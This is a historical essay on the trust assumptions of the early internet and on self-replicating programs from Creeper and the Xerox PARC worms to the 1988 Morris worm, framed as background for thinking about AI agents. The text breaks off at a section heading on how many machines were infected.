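# Early internet worms, trusting infrastructure and the lessons for AI agents

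## What the early internet took for granted

The internet is a network of networks whose machines exchange data using shared rules called the Internet Protocols. It grew out of the ARPANET, which the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) began building in the late 1960s to connect computers at research sites. People used it to log in to distant machines, move files and send mail. Soon some programs were also acting on the network by themselves, and a few copied themselves from one machine to the next. The best known of these, the Morris worm, disrupted thousands of computers in November 1988. AI agents again raise the practical question of how far a network can trust programs that act unattended. These agents are language models that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a command line.

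*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reports that the internet linked a little over 60,000 computers in the autumn of 1988. Most were in universities, laboratories and military installations. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis) describes the users as academic, corporate and government researchers who wanted to exchange information to help their work. There was no web yet, and hardly anyone had a connection at home. Administrators often knew one another, at least by mail.

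A computer connected to a network is called a host. To get into one, a user normally presents a credential, meaning a password, key or token that proves a right of access. Host software came with preset settings, called defaults, which most users never changed. When somebody found a flaw, it was fixed with a change to the software called a patch, which the administrator at each site had to hear about and install.

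The terms "worm" and "virus" were also disputed at the time. Spafford defined a worm as a program that runs independently and can send a full working copy of itself to other machines, and a virus as code that adds itself to another program and runs only when that program runs. He distinguished them by how they spread rather than by intent or damage, because people disagree about both. Eichin and Rochlis preferred "virus" for the program of November 1988. They compared each running process to a host, which the intruder enters and tricks into producing copies. Spafford replied that computer people already knew what a host was without the biology. His usage is clearer for tracing how programs travel.

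### Four trust assumptions

A trust assumption is something a system takes for granted, without checking, about who or what will use it. The internet of 1988 had many, but four matter most for the history of worms.

The people who built and ran the early internet assumed that users were few and known. In a department with one shared computer, the administrator knew everybody who had an account, and if a program slowed the machine down, its owner was probably along the corridor. Access to the ARPANET relied on the same assumption. In the early 1970s, anyone with a terminal, a telephone line and the right phone number could reach any host through the network's dial-in points, which required no identification.

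Early internet sites assumed that a neighbouring machine would identify its users correctly. Berkeley's version of Unix, the operating system that many research sites ran, let a researcher with accounts on two computers in the same laboratory move between them without typing a password each time. On the second machine, she listed the first machine and her login name there as trusted. The second machine then let in anyone whom the first reported under that name. This made the first machine a trusted host, a machine whose users another machine admits without a password. The second machine was therefore no more secure than the first. Sites often set up the arrangement in both directions. Spafford notes that it had frequently led to unauthorised access and that people kept it for its "great convenience".

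Many programmers wrote network software as if every request would be well formed. Someone looking up a colleague, for example, would type a name into a directory program and get back a full name, perhaps a telephone number, and whether the colleague was logged in. The programmer set aside memory for a line of ordinary length, but several standard routines in C, the programming language in which most Unix software was written, copied in whatever arrived without checking that it fitted. An overlong line then overwrote neighbouring memory, which might hold information about what the program should do next. Experienced programmers knew of the problem, but many kept using the routines.

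The early internet took for granted that misuse happens at human speed. A person guessing a password at a terminal, at five seconds a try, would need about two weeks without sleep to work through a dictionary of 250,000 words, and someone would probably notice long before then. But every Unix user could read the file of scrambled passwords, so a program could scramble each dictionary word in the same way and look for a match without using the login prompt. Morris and Thompson (1979), in *Password Security*, measured one such trial at 1.25 milliseconds on a common minicomputer of the period, which meant a program could try the whole dictionary in about five minutes.

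These assumptions supported one another. A readable password file does little harm if everyone who can read it is a colleague, and trusting a neighbouring machine is a small risk if it has only a few dozen users, all of them human. The protection came largely from the community of people who used the machines, so it weakened as the network grew, even when the software stayed the same.

### Why the choices made sense

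Each choice gave users something they wanted. The password file, for example, was open by design. An earlier version of Unix had kept the actual passwords in a heavily protected file, which Morris and Thompson say worked badly. Protection lapsed whenever someone edited the file, backup tapes carried a readable copy, and ordinary programs could not read the user information they needed from it. On an older system at MIT, a software error had once printed the entire password file on every terminal at login. Once Unix stored only scrambled passwords, the file no longer had to be hidden, and many programs could use it. Morris and Thompson's stated goal was security "at minimal inconvenience to the users", and sites that wanted no passwords could do without them.

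Computing power was also scarce. Research sites shared machines because they could not afford one for each person, and checks used up time on them. Encryption was a bigger burden because it came in expensive, separate hardware boxes and everyone had to agree on the same method in advance, as SC Magazine's *Turning 30* recounts.

*The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988), by David Clark of MIT, one of the protocols' architects, sets out the priorities behind the internet's design. The main aim was to make existing, separately run networks work together. Seven further goals followed, in order of importance: communication should survive the loss of networks or gateways (the machines that pass traffic between networks); the internet should support several types of service; it should accommodate many kinds of network; it should permit distributed management; it should be cost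 effective; a host should be able to join with little effort; and the use of resources should be accountable. Clark stressed that a different order would have produced a different network. Survival came first because the sponsor was military, and accountability came last because an army at war cares more about mustering resources than about accounting for them in detail. A commercial network, he wrote, would reverse the positions of these two goals.

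The goal of survival also affected which machines had to be trusted. Some networks of the period kept track of each conversation in their switching machines. The internet's designers kept that record in the hosts at either end, so that it would survive if a gateway failed. Clark called this "fate-sharing" and acknowledged that it places rather more trust in the host. He was thinking of competence, since a host with faulty software would disrupt its own connections. But because gateways held no essential information about the conversations passing through them, it was also hard to detect from the middle of the network that a host was deliberately misbehaving.

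When Clark annotated the paper in 2013, he remarked that the word "security" does not appear in the list of goals and that nothing in the discussion of failures suggests malice. He found this "somewhat odd" and had trouble reconstructing his state of mind. He had put security first on a list of requirements for a future internet that he proposed around 2008.

### Whether anybody thought of security

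Some people saw the security danger before the ARPANET carried any traffic, although it is easy to conclude otherwise from Clark's list. New America's *ARPANET; Where did it all start again?* reports that histories most often stress the network's academic character, with "trust and availability trumping security". That is a fair description of the pioneers' priorities, but it doesn't mean they were all unaware of the danger.

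In October 1967 ARPA organised a task force on protecting classified information in shared computers. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), is usually called the Ware report after the task force's chairman, Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation. The task force concluded that existing technology could secure a closed environment, in which every user had a clearance and worked at a guarded terminal over a protected line, but not an open one with uncleared users, unguarded terminals and unprotected lines. It therefore considered it unwise to put sensitive information into an open system unless the owner could accept a significant risk of disclosure.

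Ware and colleagues wrote in the report that even with the best designs, users "find ways of chaining together actions" that the designers had not foreseen, sometimes with disastrous results. They wanted competent outsiders to try to break into each system before anyone certified it. They also warned that users would get around controls that annoyed them, and they expected security to cost least if designers considered it before building anything. Robert Taylor and then Lawrence Roberts, who both ran the office that created the ARPANET, represented ARPA on the steering group, so ignorance of these risks cannot explain what that office did.

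The next warning came from one of the network's builders, Bob Metcalfe, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In December 1973 he circulated a one-page memo, *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* (Metcalfe, 1973), as RFC 602, part of the numbered series in which the builders discussed their work. The memo gave three reasons why the ARPANET was open to abuse. First, sites used to controlling physical access to their computers had not secured them against remote users, and people still chose passwords such as their initials or the host's name backwards. Second, the dial-in numbers were posted publicly. Third, many people enjoyed breaking into systems, although everyone knew it was easy. In the weeks before the memo, at least two major hosts had crashed in suspicious circumstances, and two high school students in Los Angeles had obtained the most powerful password on a third.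 Metcalfe had seen the first of the four assumptions fail within four years of the network's start.

Morris and Thompson, both at Bell Laboratories, where Unix was written, studied 3,289 passwords that users had chosen freely. They found that 2,831 of them, or 86 percent, were very short, were simple strings of letters, or appeared in dictionaries and lists of names. The dictionary search alone found about a third of the passwords. They wrote that a shared system "must operate in a hostile environment", and they published their method and invited attacks on it. They also made the scrambling far slower and mixed a random number into each password, which multiplied the work of testing one guess against a large collection by up to 4,096. A defence against misuse at machine speed therefore existed nine years before the Morris worm. Morris and Thompson acknowledged that users could still choose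 weak passwords, such as a wife's name, because the program urged them to pick better ones but did not require it.

The military was encrypting its own traffic, a fact that the historian Bradley Fidler argues is left out of the usual story of the early internet in Xconomy's *What ARPANET’s History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019). Design of an encryption system for defence and intelligence users began in 1973, and the system was working by 1976. *Edge Cryptography and the Codevelopment of Computer Networks and Cybersecurity* (2017), by Fidler and DuPont, examines the device involved, the private line interface, which sat at the edge of the ARPANET and encrypted messages before they crossed it. According to the newsletter Keyed In's summary of the argument, this let defence users share the civilian network without imposing their precautions on everybody else. The military moved its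 hosts to a separate network in 1983 because it was worried by the number of people who now had access.

That history largely explains why the warnings changed so little. People with secrets to protect had in effect followed Ware's advice and kept them out of the open environment. That left a research network whose users saw little worth stealing and a good deal to lose from inconvenience. The warnings also did not circulate widely. The Defense Department had classified the Ware report as Confidential because readers might take it for official policy, although by its own account it held nothing that a well-stocked technical library lacked. Ware wrote in a later foreword that civil agencies and industry at large generally had no access to the report until ARPA declassified it in 1975.

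There were also chances to build user identification and encryption into the protocols. Xconomy describes a proposal to have the network identify its users, which failed to win support before the protocols of 1983. Accounts differ on why encryption was left out. According to KnowBe4's *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws*, Vint Cerf, who designed the core protocols with Robert Kahn, has said that he was in a hurry to find out whether they worked and did not want to stop to add it. He has also doubted whether people would have adopted a network that was harder to use. The same page quotes a summary of *Net of Insecurity*, a Washington Post investigation (Timberg, 2015), according to which Cerf and Kahn did try to build encryption in and the National Security Agency resisted in 1978. Both accounts may be true, though the second is one step further removed from the people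 involved. Either way, encryption would not have addressed most of the four assumptions, because it hides traffic from eavesdroppers but does not protect against a guessable password or a host that vouches for the wrong person.

By contrast, the group writing the rival OSI network standards began work on security in about 1982, and its standard for connecting applications had a place to add an identity check, according to Day (2026) in *Security issues are not discussed in this memo*, a thread on an internet history mailing list. The internet's protocols still won, and one of their stated goals, being easy to join, probably mattered more than security to the sites choosing between them.

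The protocols left it to the hosts to identify who was using the network, though the protocols' designers had at least considered doing otherwise. Programmers and administrators made the more trusting choices on the hosts. They had no central authority over them and would have borne the burden of any extra precautions themselves. Ricker (2026), who worked in computer security at the defence contractor MITRE in the 1980s, recalls in the same thread that his colleagues repeatedly urged the company's own computer department to protect the hosts that had dial-in modems. The department did not respond. Then one weekend it introduced a set of new precautions without explanation, and the security staff learned only later that intruders had been coming in through those modems.

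## Self-running programs and break-ins before November 1988

The first programs that moved around the ARPANET by themselves had the permission of everyone whose machines they visited. In the early 1970s Bob Thomas worked at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), the company that built the ARPANET's switching machines. He was developing software that would let an application leave a busy computer and carry on at an idle one, such as one on the west coast, where it was still early morning. He wrote Creeper to demonstrate the idea. According to *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982), Creeper started to print a file on one host, stopped, opened a connection to another host, transferred itself there along with its files and started running again. Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that sometimes copied itself as well as moving.

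In OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014), Tomlinson described the operators of the other hosts as collaborators, whose permission BBN had needed to install the software that Creeper used. He said Creeper could have visited at most 28 hosts and that BBN ran it only a few times. Popular histories still often call it the first malicious program, which Kopriva (2021), in *50 years of malware?*, blames on writers who repeat a good story without checking its sources. Tomlinson wrote Reaper, which visited each host and shut down any Creeper it found, because he knew a bug might keep a copy from recognising a place it had already visited, so that it went on multiplying forever. He also said he wrote Reaper purely for the satisfaction.

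Thomas and Tomlinson relied on users being few and known, which they were. Reaper worked because there were only 28 hosts to check and every operator had agreed to let BBN's programs in. Nothing had gone wrong, so nobody changed anything. The idea of moving programs to idle machines made little progress afterwards because, as Tomlinson recalled, it was usually simpler to buy another computer or move the data.

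### The worms at Xerox PARC

John Shoch and Jon Hupp took up the idea at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where more than 100 Alto computers shared a local network and many sat idle at night. They wanted to use the Altos as one large machine. They named their programs after the "tapeworm" in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, a program that nobody can kill as long as the network exists.

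Each worm consisted of segments, each running on a separate computer. To grow, a segment went through the host numbers in ascending order, sending each host a short query to check whether it was free. An idle Alto normally ran a memory test, and the test program replied that the machine was free. The segment then sent a request over the network to restart the Alto and supplied a copy of itself as the program to load. The segments also exchanged regular status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed and added a replacement.

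A worm segment could not force a restart on an Alto that was running something else. The worms also had no software for writing to local disks, so they could not damage a disk left in the drive. Shoch and Hupp thought these limits were necessary because a worm depended on the cooperation of many users, who needed some confidence in its writers' judgment.

Some of the worms did useful work. One displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another telephoned people with wake-up calls, and kept the list of calls in every segment so that it would survive if a machine failed. Shoch and Hupp also used worms to divide the work of drawing animated pictures among machines. The most practical use was testing the network. Certain pairs of Altos made more errors than others when they exchanged data, and finding them by hand would have meant starting a test program on every machine,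 so a worm loaded the test onto as many as 120 machines.

Early in the experiments, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight on a few machines to test the mechanism. In the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. Whenever somebody restarted one, the worm loaded itself and crashed the machine again. This left the worm still short of a segment, so it kept searching for another machine. Nobody could tell which machines still held a live segment, and some machines were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had become corrupted as it moved between machines. They had worried about something like this and had included an emergency stop, a special message that made every segment halt whatever it was doing. They sent it and the worm stopped, leaving 100 crashed computers around the building.

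Everyone involved was known and well-meaning, so the assumption about users had held. But the worm had spread while the people who wrote it were asleep, and their only remedy for the delay was the emergency stop. If their suspicion about the corrupted copy was right, idle machines had also loaded a damaged program because a neighbouring machine supplied it.

Shoch and Hupp made the segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. A segment that repeatedly failed to receive the others' reports now shut down, on the assumption that it was the faulty one. They also wrote a separate "worm watcher" program that monitored the network, logged what each segment did and could shrink or stop a worm that grew beyond set limits. After the test period the worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month. In 1980 Shoch and Hupp offered their paper on the worms to internet researchers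 in *Notes on the "Worm" programs*.

### The ARPANET collapse of October 1980

On 27 October 1980 the ARPANET became unusable for several hours, although no one had attacked it and no program had copied itself. *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (Rosen, 1981) explained the outage from BBN's perspective.

The ARPANET's switching machines regularly sent out updates about which neighbours they could reach and how long messages took to get there. A machine that received a new update passed it on to all its neighbours, so the update usually reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second. Every update carried a number from 0 to 63 to show which was newest, and after 63 the count started again at 0. The machines treated the higher of two numbers as newer if the gap between them was 32 or less. If the gap was larger, they treated the lower one as newer, because the count had presumably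 started again.

Just before the collapse, two neighbouring machines had faulty hardware, and at least one was losing bits, the ones and zeros in which computers store numbers. Rosen concluded that a single update, number 44 (101100 in binary), had probably lost one bit and become number 40 (101000), then lost another and become number 8 (001000). By the machines' rule, 44 was newer than 40, and 40 was newer than 8, by a gap of exactly 32. But 8 was also newer than 44, because that gap was 36, so the three updates kept replacing one another. Every switching machine kept accepting and forwarding all three until it had too little memory and processing time left to keep its lines open.

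BBN's engineers had designed the updates carefully but left a gap in the checks that a neighbour's messages were well formed. The machines could detect damage to an update on the line, but when they had to resend one, they rebuilt it from tables in memory that they didn't check often enough. The engineers had judged constant checking too much overhead for a problem that might arise once a year. The hardware had its own error check, but BBN had switched it off because it gave too many false alarms, and each one halted the machine until somebody came to restart it.

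Restarting individual machines did not help, because they picked up the bad updates again as soon as they rejoined the network. Within an hour the staff worked out that every machine should ignore updates from the one where the trouble started, which was down anyway. Sending out such a patch normally took minutes, but during the collapse it could take three or four hours, because most switching machines were unattended and BBN could control them only through the network that had failed. PARC could send its emergency stop over a network that still carried messages.

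BBN decided to change the rule so that a gap of exactly 32 no longer made the higher number newer, which would break the circle. It also expected its next generation of hardware to correct single lost bits. Rosen thought a more general remedy was needed, since another process might run out of control next time. He proposed an alarm that would detect when one process was using too much of a machine and automatically put the machine into a state from which staff could reload it remotely.

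### Break-ins at Stanford and Berkeley

In 1986 intruders used the trust between hosts to break into many Unix computers at Stanford. On 4 September Reid (1986), in *Security breakin at Stanford*, warned colleagues at the computer maker DEC that someone had broken into nearly every Unix computer on campus. Stanford staff had stopped counting at 50. Twelve days later Reid (1986), in *Massive UNIX breakins at Stanford*, put the number at perhaps 30 to 60 and explained that nobody had kept records.

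The break-in began on a computer that passed mail between campus systems. Its "guest" account had the password "guest", the kind of weakness Metcalfe had complained about in 1973. It also ran an old version of Unix with well-known flaws, because nobody had much reason to update a machine that only handled mail. After taking control of it, the intruder could pose as any of its users. He then moved on to machines that treated it as a trusted host and repeated the process on each.

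Reid attributed the number of permissions left in place mostly to convenience. To copy a file to a machine they rarely used, people had to add themselves to a permission file there, because the copying command had no way to ask for a password. Removing the entry afterwards was a nuisance, so they put it off and forgot. The experts everybody called for help were the worst offenders, because they left permissions on machines all over the campus and usually had the widest access on their own machines.

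Reid recommended redesigning the commands so that users could type a password when one was needed, and he thought managers could reasonably ban permission files or drastically limit them. He checked five machines at DEC, found the same weakness on all of them and urged managers to look for entries that named outside hosts. But the trusted-host arrangement remained in common use. Later that month someone at MITRE forwarded Reid's account to the mailing list for the internet's core protocols, remarking that it had little to do with the protocols themselves. This was true, so the people best placed to change the network could regard the problem as someone else's responsibility.

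Across the bay, the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory had found an intruder in August because its accounts did not balance after someone added a user without a billing address. Soon after, the National Computer Security Center, a US government body, reported that someone at the laboratory had tried to break into one of its machines. The laboratory decided to let the intruder continue so it could watch him. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer by training, and his colleagues attached printers to the incoming lines to record every keystroke without leaving anything on the computers that the intruder could notice.

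Stoll (1988) reported in *Stalking the Wily Hacker* that over ten months the intruder tried about 450 computers, most of them military, and entered more than 30. About half were unavailable. On the 220 he could reach, he tried obvious account names and trivial passwords, often the manufacturer's defaults. These got him into about 5 percent, or about eleven machines, including 2 percent where he gained a system manager's powers. He must therefore have entered many of the others by different means. For instance, he searched files and mail for passwords that users had written down, and he copied scrambled password files to his own computer. Within a week he would return with correct passwords, evidently after running the kind of dictionary search that Morris and Thompson had described in 1979.

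Stoll considered 5 percent a minimum for the whole internet, since he expected military machines to be better protected than civilian ones. Few people noticed the attempts, and only five sites contacted the laboratory after detecting one. People still assumed that an administrator would spot a stranger, which had made sense in small departments but no longer did. Stoll admitted that his own laboratory's staff had given security little thought because they believed nobody would be interested in their research.

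Finding someone to report to was nearly as hard as tracing the intruder. Stoll's group started with the local district attorney, then dealt with the FBI, the Air Force's investigators and the German federal police as the trail led through a defence contractor in Virginia to Germany. No agency had clear responsibility, and a common answer was, "That's an interesting problem, but it's not our bailiwick." Police were fairly uninterested until someone could estimate the losses, and the FBI became much more interested as new computer crime laws took effect. The laboratory eventually planted fake files about missile defence research, and the intruder spent more than an hour reading them, long enough for telephone technicians to complete the trace.

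The laboratory then made passwords expire, deleted expired accounts and abolished shared ones. It kept its alarms and hired a student to look for remaining holes. Rebuilding every system from scratch was the only sure way to remove whatever the intruder had left behind, but the laboratory did not do this because it was impractical with dozens of computers and over a thousand users. Stoll asked for a central clearinghouse to receive reports of flaws and distribute trustworthy fixes, which at the time spread unevenly or not at all.

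### The Christmas Tree program

In December 1987 a program spread by using trust between people. According to Network World's *Christmas in March?* (1999), a German student wrote a program that drew a Christmas tree on an IBM terminal and mailed it to some friends. When a recipient ran it, the program also sent a copy to everyone in the user's file of mail addresses. Some of the addresses were mailing lists, so one copy could reach many people.

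The program spread through BITNET, a network that linked universities, and into IBM's corporate network. Capek, Chess and colleagues (2003), writing from IBM, say it clogged networks worldwide. IBM said at the time that the program had jammed its mail for up to 90 minutes and done no permanent damage, though the company had to cut some connections temporarily.

*Christmas in March?* calls the program a virus, and Capek and colleagues call it a worm. It did not quite fit Spafford's definition of either, since it did not attach itself to another program and could not run until a person started it. People started it because it came from someone they knew. A familiar name had been a reasonable basis for trust when colleagues chose to send every message themselves, but it was a poor one once a program could send mail in a colleague's name, far faster than the colleague could have typed it. Cutting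 the connections stopped the traffic but did not fix that weakness, and twelve years later Network World saw little sign that anyone had learned from the incident.

### What was known by autumn 1988

The internet was safe from that program, which ran only on a type of IBM system that few internet hosts used. But anyone who followed the technical literature in 1988 could have read about most of the ingredients of a worse one. Stoll's article appeared that May in the journal that had published Shoch and Hupp's in 1982, and Reid's account had been on public mailing lists since 1986.

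Self-running programs and break-ins had caused trouble separately before November 1988. The PARC worm copied itself without help, but only onto idle machines that accepted a request to load it. The Stanford intruder used trusted hosts to enter machines without their owners' permission, but he had to move from one to the next himself. Stoll watched one intruder for most of a year and never saw him plant a virus. Nobody had yet faced a program that broke into hosts across the internet and copied itself from one to the next without a person's help.

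## The Morris worm, November 1988

On the evening of Wednesday 2 November 1988, a worm began to spread across the internet. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, had written it, and a jury later convicted him. His father had co-written *Password Security* nine years earlier. Researchers at several universities captured copies of the worm that night and took them apart. They had only machine code, the form a computer runs, so they first had to translate it into code a person could read. Spafford at Purdue University, Eichin and Rochlis at MIT, and Donn Seeley at the University of Utah were close to this work and wrote the most detailed accounts of it. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* describes a reconstruction of more than 3,200 lines. Spafford's *The Internet Worm Program* draws on two reconstructions that separate groups made independently.

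The worm had two parts, a 99-line starter program and a main program. A new machine received and compiled the starter, which then fetched the main program from the machine the starter came from. The main program had versions for Sun 3 workstations and VAX minicomputers, both running Berkeley's Unix or a system derived from it. The program collected the names of other hosts from files on the machine, then tried to break into those hosts, starting with gateways.

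### Four ways in

The worm entered many VAX machines through finger, a program for looking up colleagues. Finger read requests with a C routine that did not check their length. The programmers had assumed that every request would be well formed. The worm sent a request that was slightly too long, and the excess made the machine run the worm's instructions. According to Eichin and Rochlis, the faulty routine survived only for compatibility with older software, and nobody should have needed it after 1979. In May 1988, students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, apparently broke in through a similar flaw in a different version of finger. The administrator there noticed that Berkeley's version had the flaw too and wrote to Berkeley about it, but Seeley reports that nobody appreciated how serious it was.

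Sendmail, the program that handled mail on most Berkeley Unix machines, had a testing option that let a tester address a message to a program instead of a person. The machine would then run that program with the message as its input. Testers valued the option because sendmail was hard to set up and few administrators understood it. But anyone who connected to the mail service could turn it on, which was safe only if users were few and known. The worm turned it on and mailed itself in. Eric Allman, who wrote sendmail, told Seeley that the hole came from two features that were each harmless alone. Programmers had opened it by accident while fixing earlier security flaws.

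Several people had also reported to Berkeley that one release of its Unix came with the testing option available by default, yet the next release and Sun's version still did. Project Athena, MIT's campus computing project, had disabled the option on its own machines. Eichin and Rochlis doubted that many sites without sendmail's source code, the text that programmers write and edit, could have been as careful.

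Once it was on a machine, the worm searched the open file of scrambled passwords for matches, much as Morris and Thompson had described in 1979. It first guessed details such as the user's own name, then tried a list of 432 words, and finally the machine's spelling dictionary of more than 24,000. Spafford writes that at some sites it quickly guessed over half of the passwords. The guessing left no trace in the security logs. The people who had left the file open trusted colleagues not to misuse it and assumed that anyone who did would be slow. Eichin and Rochlis thought the open file violated least privilege, the principle of giving a program or user only the access its task requires, because most programs didn't need a list of everybody's scrambled passwords.

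The worm used guessed passwords mainly to reach other machines. It looked for hosts where the same user had an account and tried the same password there. It also used each infected host's lists of trusted machines. These lists named the machines that the host would admit, and because trust was often mutual, those machines would often admit the host too. A machine that did so relied on the infected host to identify the user correctly.

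At MIT's Statistics Center, the worm entered one Sun workstation through a guest account with a weak password and the account of a former staff member. It then spread to every host in the centre. The staff tried for some time to remove it, but their machines kept reinfecting one another. Brian Reid had described a human intruder doing much the same at Stanford two years earlier.

People had reported each of the four weaknesses, or a similar one, before November 1988. The flaws in finger and sendmail were fairly easy to fix once somebody understood them. Seeley expected the problems with passwords and trusted hosts to be much harder to fix. Users disliked typing a password each time they moved to a neighbouring machine, and he thought that people who had to remember many passwords would probably write them down.

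### Why the machines stopped working

A single copy of the worm did little harm, since it spent much of its time waiting. Machines failed because copies piled up. Morris had included a check, apparently to prevent this. A new copy tried to contact any copy already running on the same machine. If it found one, each produced a random number, and the two numbers together determined which should stop.

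One copy in seven, chosen at random, skipped the check for other copies and would never stop by itself. Outsiders did not know why Morris had added this rule. Spafford suggested that it may have been a defence against administrators, who could otherwise have run a fake copy that told the real ones to quit. Seeley thought it might be a precaution in case an existing copy had frozen.

The rule could overload a machine. One computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged over 225 attempts to infect it through finger between midnight and 7.30 on Thursday morning, or about one every two minutes. If every attempt had succeeded, one seventh of the copies, or about 32, would never have stopped, and a perfect check would have reduced the other 193 or so to one. These figures are a rough illustration, not an estimate of what happened in Chicago, because the log recorded attempts rather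 than infections.

The check was unreliable. If several copies arrived within a few seconds, they could fail to find each other, and later checks could then find only one of them. On a slow machine, two copies could take too long to exchange messages and give up. The more copies a machine was running, the slower it became, and the more often the check failed. Even a copy selected to quit kept running until it had tried many passwords. New copies also had no record of where the worm had already been, so they soon tried to reinfect the machine they had come from.

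Seeley recorded what this did to the main computer in Utah's computer science department, which the worm entered at 11.49 on Wednesday night, Eastern time. At that hour the machine normally had between half a job and two jobs waiting to run. After 72 minutes it had 16. Five minutes later it reached its limit of 100 running processes and nobody could use it. Jeff Forys, who was looking after the machine, killed the worms, but within about 20 minutes more had returned than before. He shut the machine down, and when it was running again later that night, the load rose even higher.

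Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overloading, while Seeley gave more weight to the other faults. The Utah record supports Seeley's view. At the Chicago rate, the rule would have produced only five or six permanent copies in 77 minutes, far too few to fill the machine. The comparison is rough because some machines were attacked much more heavily than others and not all of the 100 processes were worms. Still, copies that were slow to stop must have accounted for much of the load.

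### The first two days

Cornell's mail logs record tests of the sendmail route from 19 October onwards. Eichin and Rochlis report that the worm ran at Cornell at 5.02 on Wednesday afternoon and reached a second machine there two minutes later. This run may have been another test. Some people at Harvard believed that Morris launched the worm from a machine at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, which he had logged in to from Cornell. That machine had the worm by about six o'clock. A memorandum that Scherlis and a colleague wrote at DARPA puts the first reports from outside Cornell at about nine, roughly four hours after the worm ran at Cornell.

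The worm entered a gateway machine at Berkeley at 10.04 pm, and Mike Karels and Phil Lapsley soon noticed that it was unusually busy. By 11.40 the Berkeley group had worked out that the worm was using sendmail and trusted hosts, and they began shutting down other network services as a precaution. At MIT's Media Laboratory, Pascal Chesnais and colleagues had seen strange processes after ten o'clock. They had assumed a local program was out of control, killed the processes and gone out for dinner.

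Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center, who was working with the Berkeley group, sent the first public warning to the mailing list for the internet's core protocols. "We are under attack," he wrote. He named five affected sites and advised others to turn off several network services. Spafford's chronology gives the time as 2.38 on Thursday morning, while Seeley and *With Microscope and Tweezers* both give 2.28.

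An hour later Andy Sudduth, a friend of Morris's at Harvard, anonymously posted a better warning to the same list. He had spoken to Morris by telephone, and he gave three pieces of advice. One concerned the flaw in finger, which none of the investigators had found yet. His message ended, "Hope this helps, but more, I hope it is a hoax." Almost nobody saw it in time, because it was stuck at a mail relay that the operators had shut down to fight the worm. Eichin and Rochlis write that it waited there for 20 hours, but the mail headers they reproduce show a wait of almost 47. The message reached MIT on Saturday morning, more than two days after Sudduth sent it.

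Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out the first patch, which closed the hole in sendmail, at about six on Thursday morning. He also suggested renaming the compiler, because the worm needed it to build itself on a new machine. This worked however the worm got in, including by routes that nobody had discovered. At 7.30, Spafford, at Purdue, couldn't read his mail, which included Bostic's message, because his machines were overloaded. He suspected a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. He read the message at 8.18 and forwarded it to more than 30 other administrators, most of whom had heard nothing until then.

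At 11.30 the Defense Communications Agency blocked the machines that passed mail between the Arpanet and Milnet, the separate military network, and kept them blocked until eleven the next morning. By noon SRI, a research institute in California, had shut down over 120 computers in one of its centres. At 2.50 pm, staff at Purdue discovered that the worm had returned to machines with Bostic's sendmail patch, because it had other ways in. Spafford complains that people at Berkeley and MIT had known for over 12 hours that the patch was not enough but had not announced this.

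Several people discovered the finger route independently. Edward Wang at Berkeley worked it out at about eight in the morning, but his colleagues did not read his mail until that night or later. At six in the evening, Ron Hoffmann of MIT saw the worm running on a machine with a safe version of sendmail. The worm was using an account that only the finger service used, so he concluded that it had come in through finger. His colleague Bill Sommerfeld guessed how the flaw worked and confirmed it with a harmless test program. Two people at Purdue made the same discovery at about the same time, but a fault in their mail system stopped their explanation from leaving the university.

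Bostic posted patches for both flaws that evening. Many sites did not get them until Friday, because the patches arrived corrupted. Spafford puts the posting at 7.19 pm Eastern, but Seeley puts it at 7.18 pm Pacific, which is 10.18 pm Eastern. Eichin and Rochlis agree with Seeley, so Spafford probably forgot to convert the time. If so, even the fastest sites waited more than 24 hours after the first reports for a complete set of patches.

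The MIT group began taking the worm apart in earnest after midnight and finished at five on Friday morning, four hours before Berkeley. The two groups exchanged their work but did not publish the reconstructed code. When the MIT group rang Berkeley at 5.45 am, they had trouble persuading the man who answered that they were not the culprits. They gave him a number he could look up in an official directory, but he never called back. Eichin and Rochlis wondered how an administrator who received a patch in the middle of the night could know that it came from Bostic and did not contain a new hole.

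### Sites that cut themselves off

Disconnecting was a natural reaction to a program that came in over the network. At 3.10 on Thursday morning, Chesnais posted a notice saying that the Media Laboratory would not accept or send outside mail until someone found a way to kill the worm and to tell everyone how without using mail. As he recognized, the patches and advice were travelling over the same network as the worm, mostly as mail.

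Eichin and Rochlis called cutting off mail a serious mistake. It closed only one of the worm's routes, so a site that did nothing else was still exposed through finger, passwords and trusted hosts, and could no longer receive instructions for closing those. Sites that relied on it to relay their mail lost the instructions too. Sudduth's message was the worst case, but relays elsewhere also delayed important mail by up to 20 hours. Spafford's warning, sent at 8.18 on Thursday morning, reached the University of Maryland at nine that night.

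Fully disconnecting a site stopped new infections from outside. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report to Congress by its audit agency, the GAO, found that this was effective in the short run but made it harder to spread news about fixes. How much disconnecting hurt a site therefore depended on whether its staff had another source of information.

Bellcore, the research company of the regional telephone companies, shut down most of its network on Thursday morning. Perry Metzger, who was there, recalls in Metzger (1998), *Re: 10th anniversary of the Internet Worm*, that it was mostly running again that evening. He describes removing the worm from one machine as very easy, but preventing immediate reinfection as hard, which meant dividing the network into sections and cleaning every machine in a section before reconnecting it. Metzger had been following the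 work at Berkeley and elsewhere by telephone. Administrators without such contacts would have had more trouble. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, researchers received conflicting advice about fixes and had no Unix expert on site to tell them which to trust.

MIT and Berkeley stayed on the network, although parts of MIT disconnected. Staying connected exposed them to further attacks, but it also let the two groups exchange code and send out what they learned. Spafford concluded that people needed a way to share such information outside the network before the next crisis.

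### How many machines

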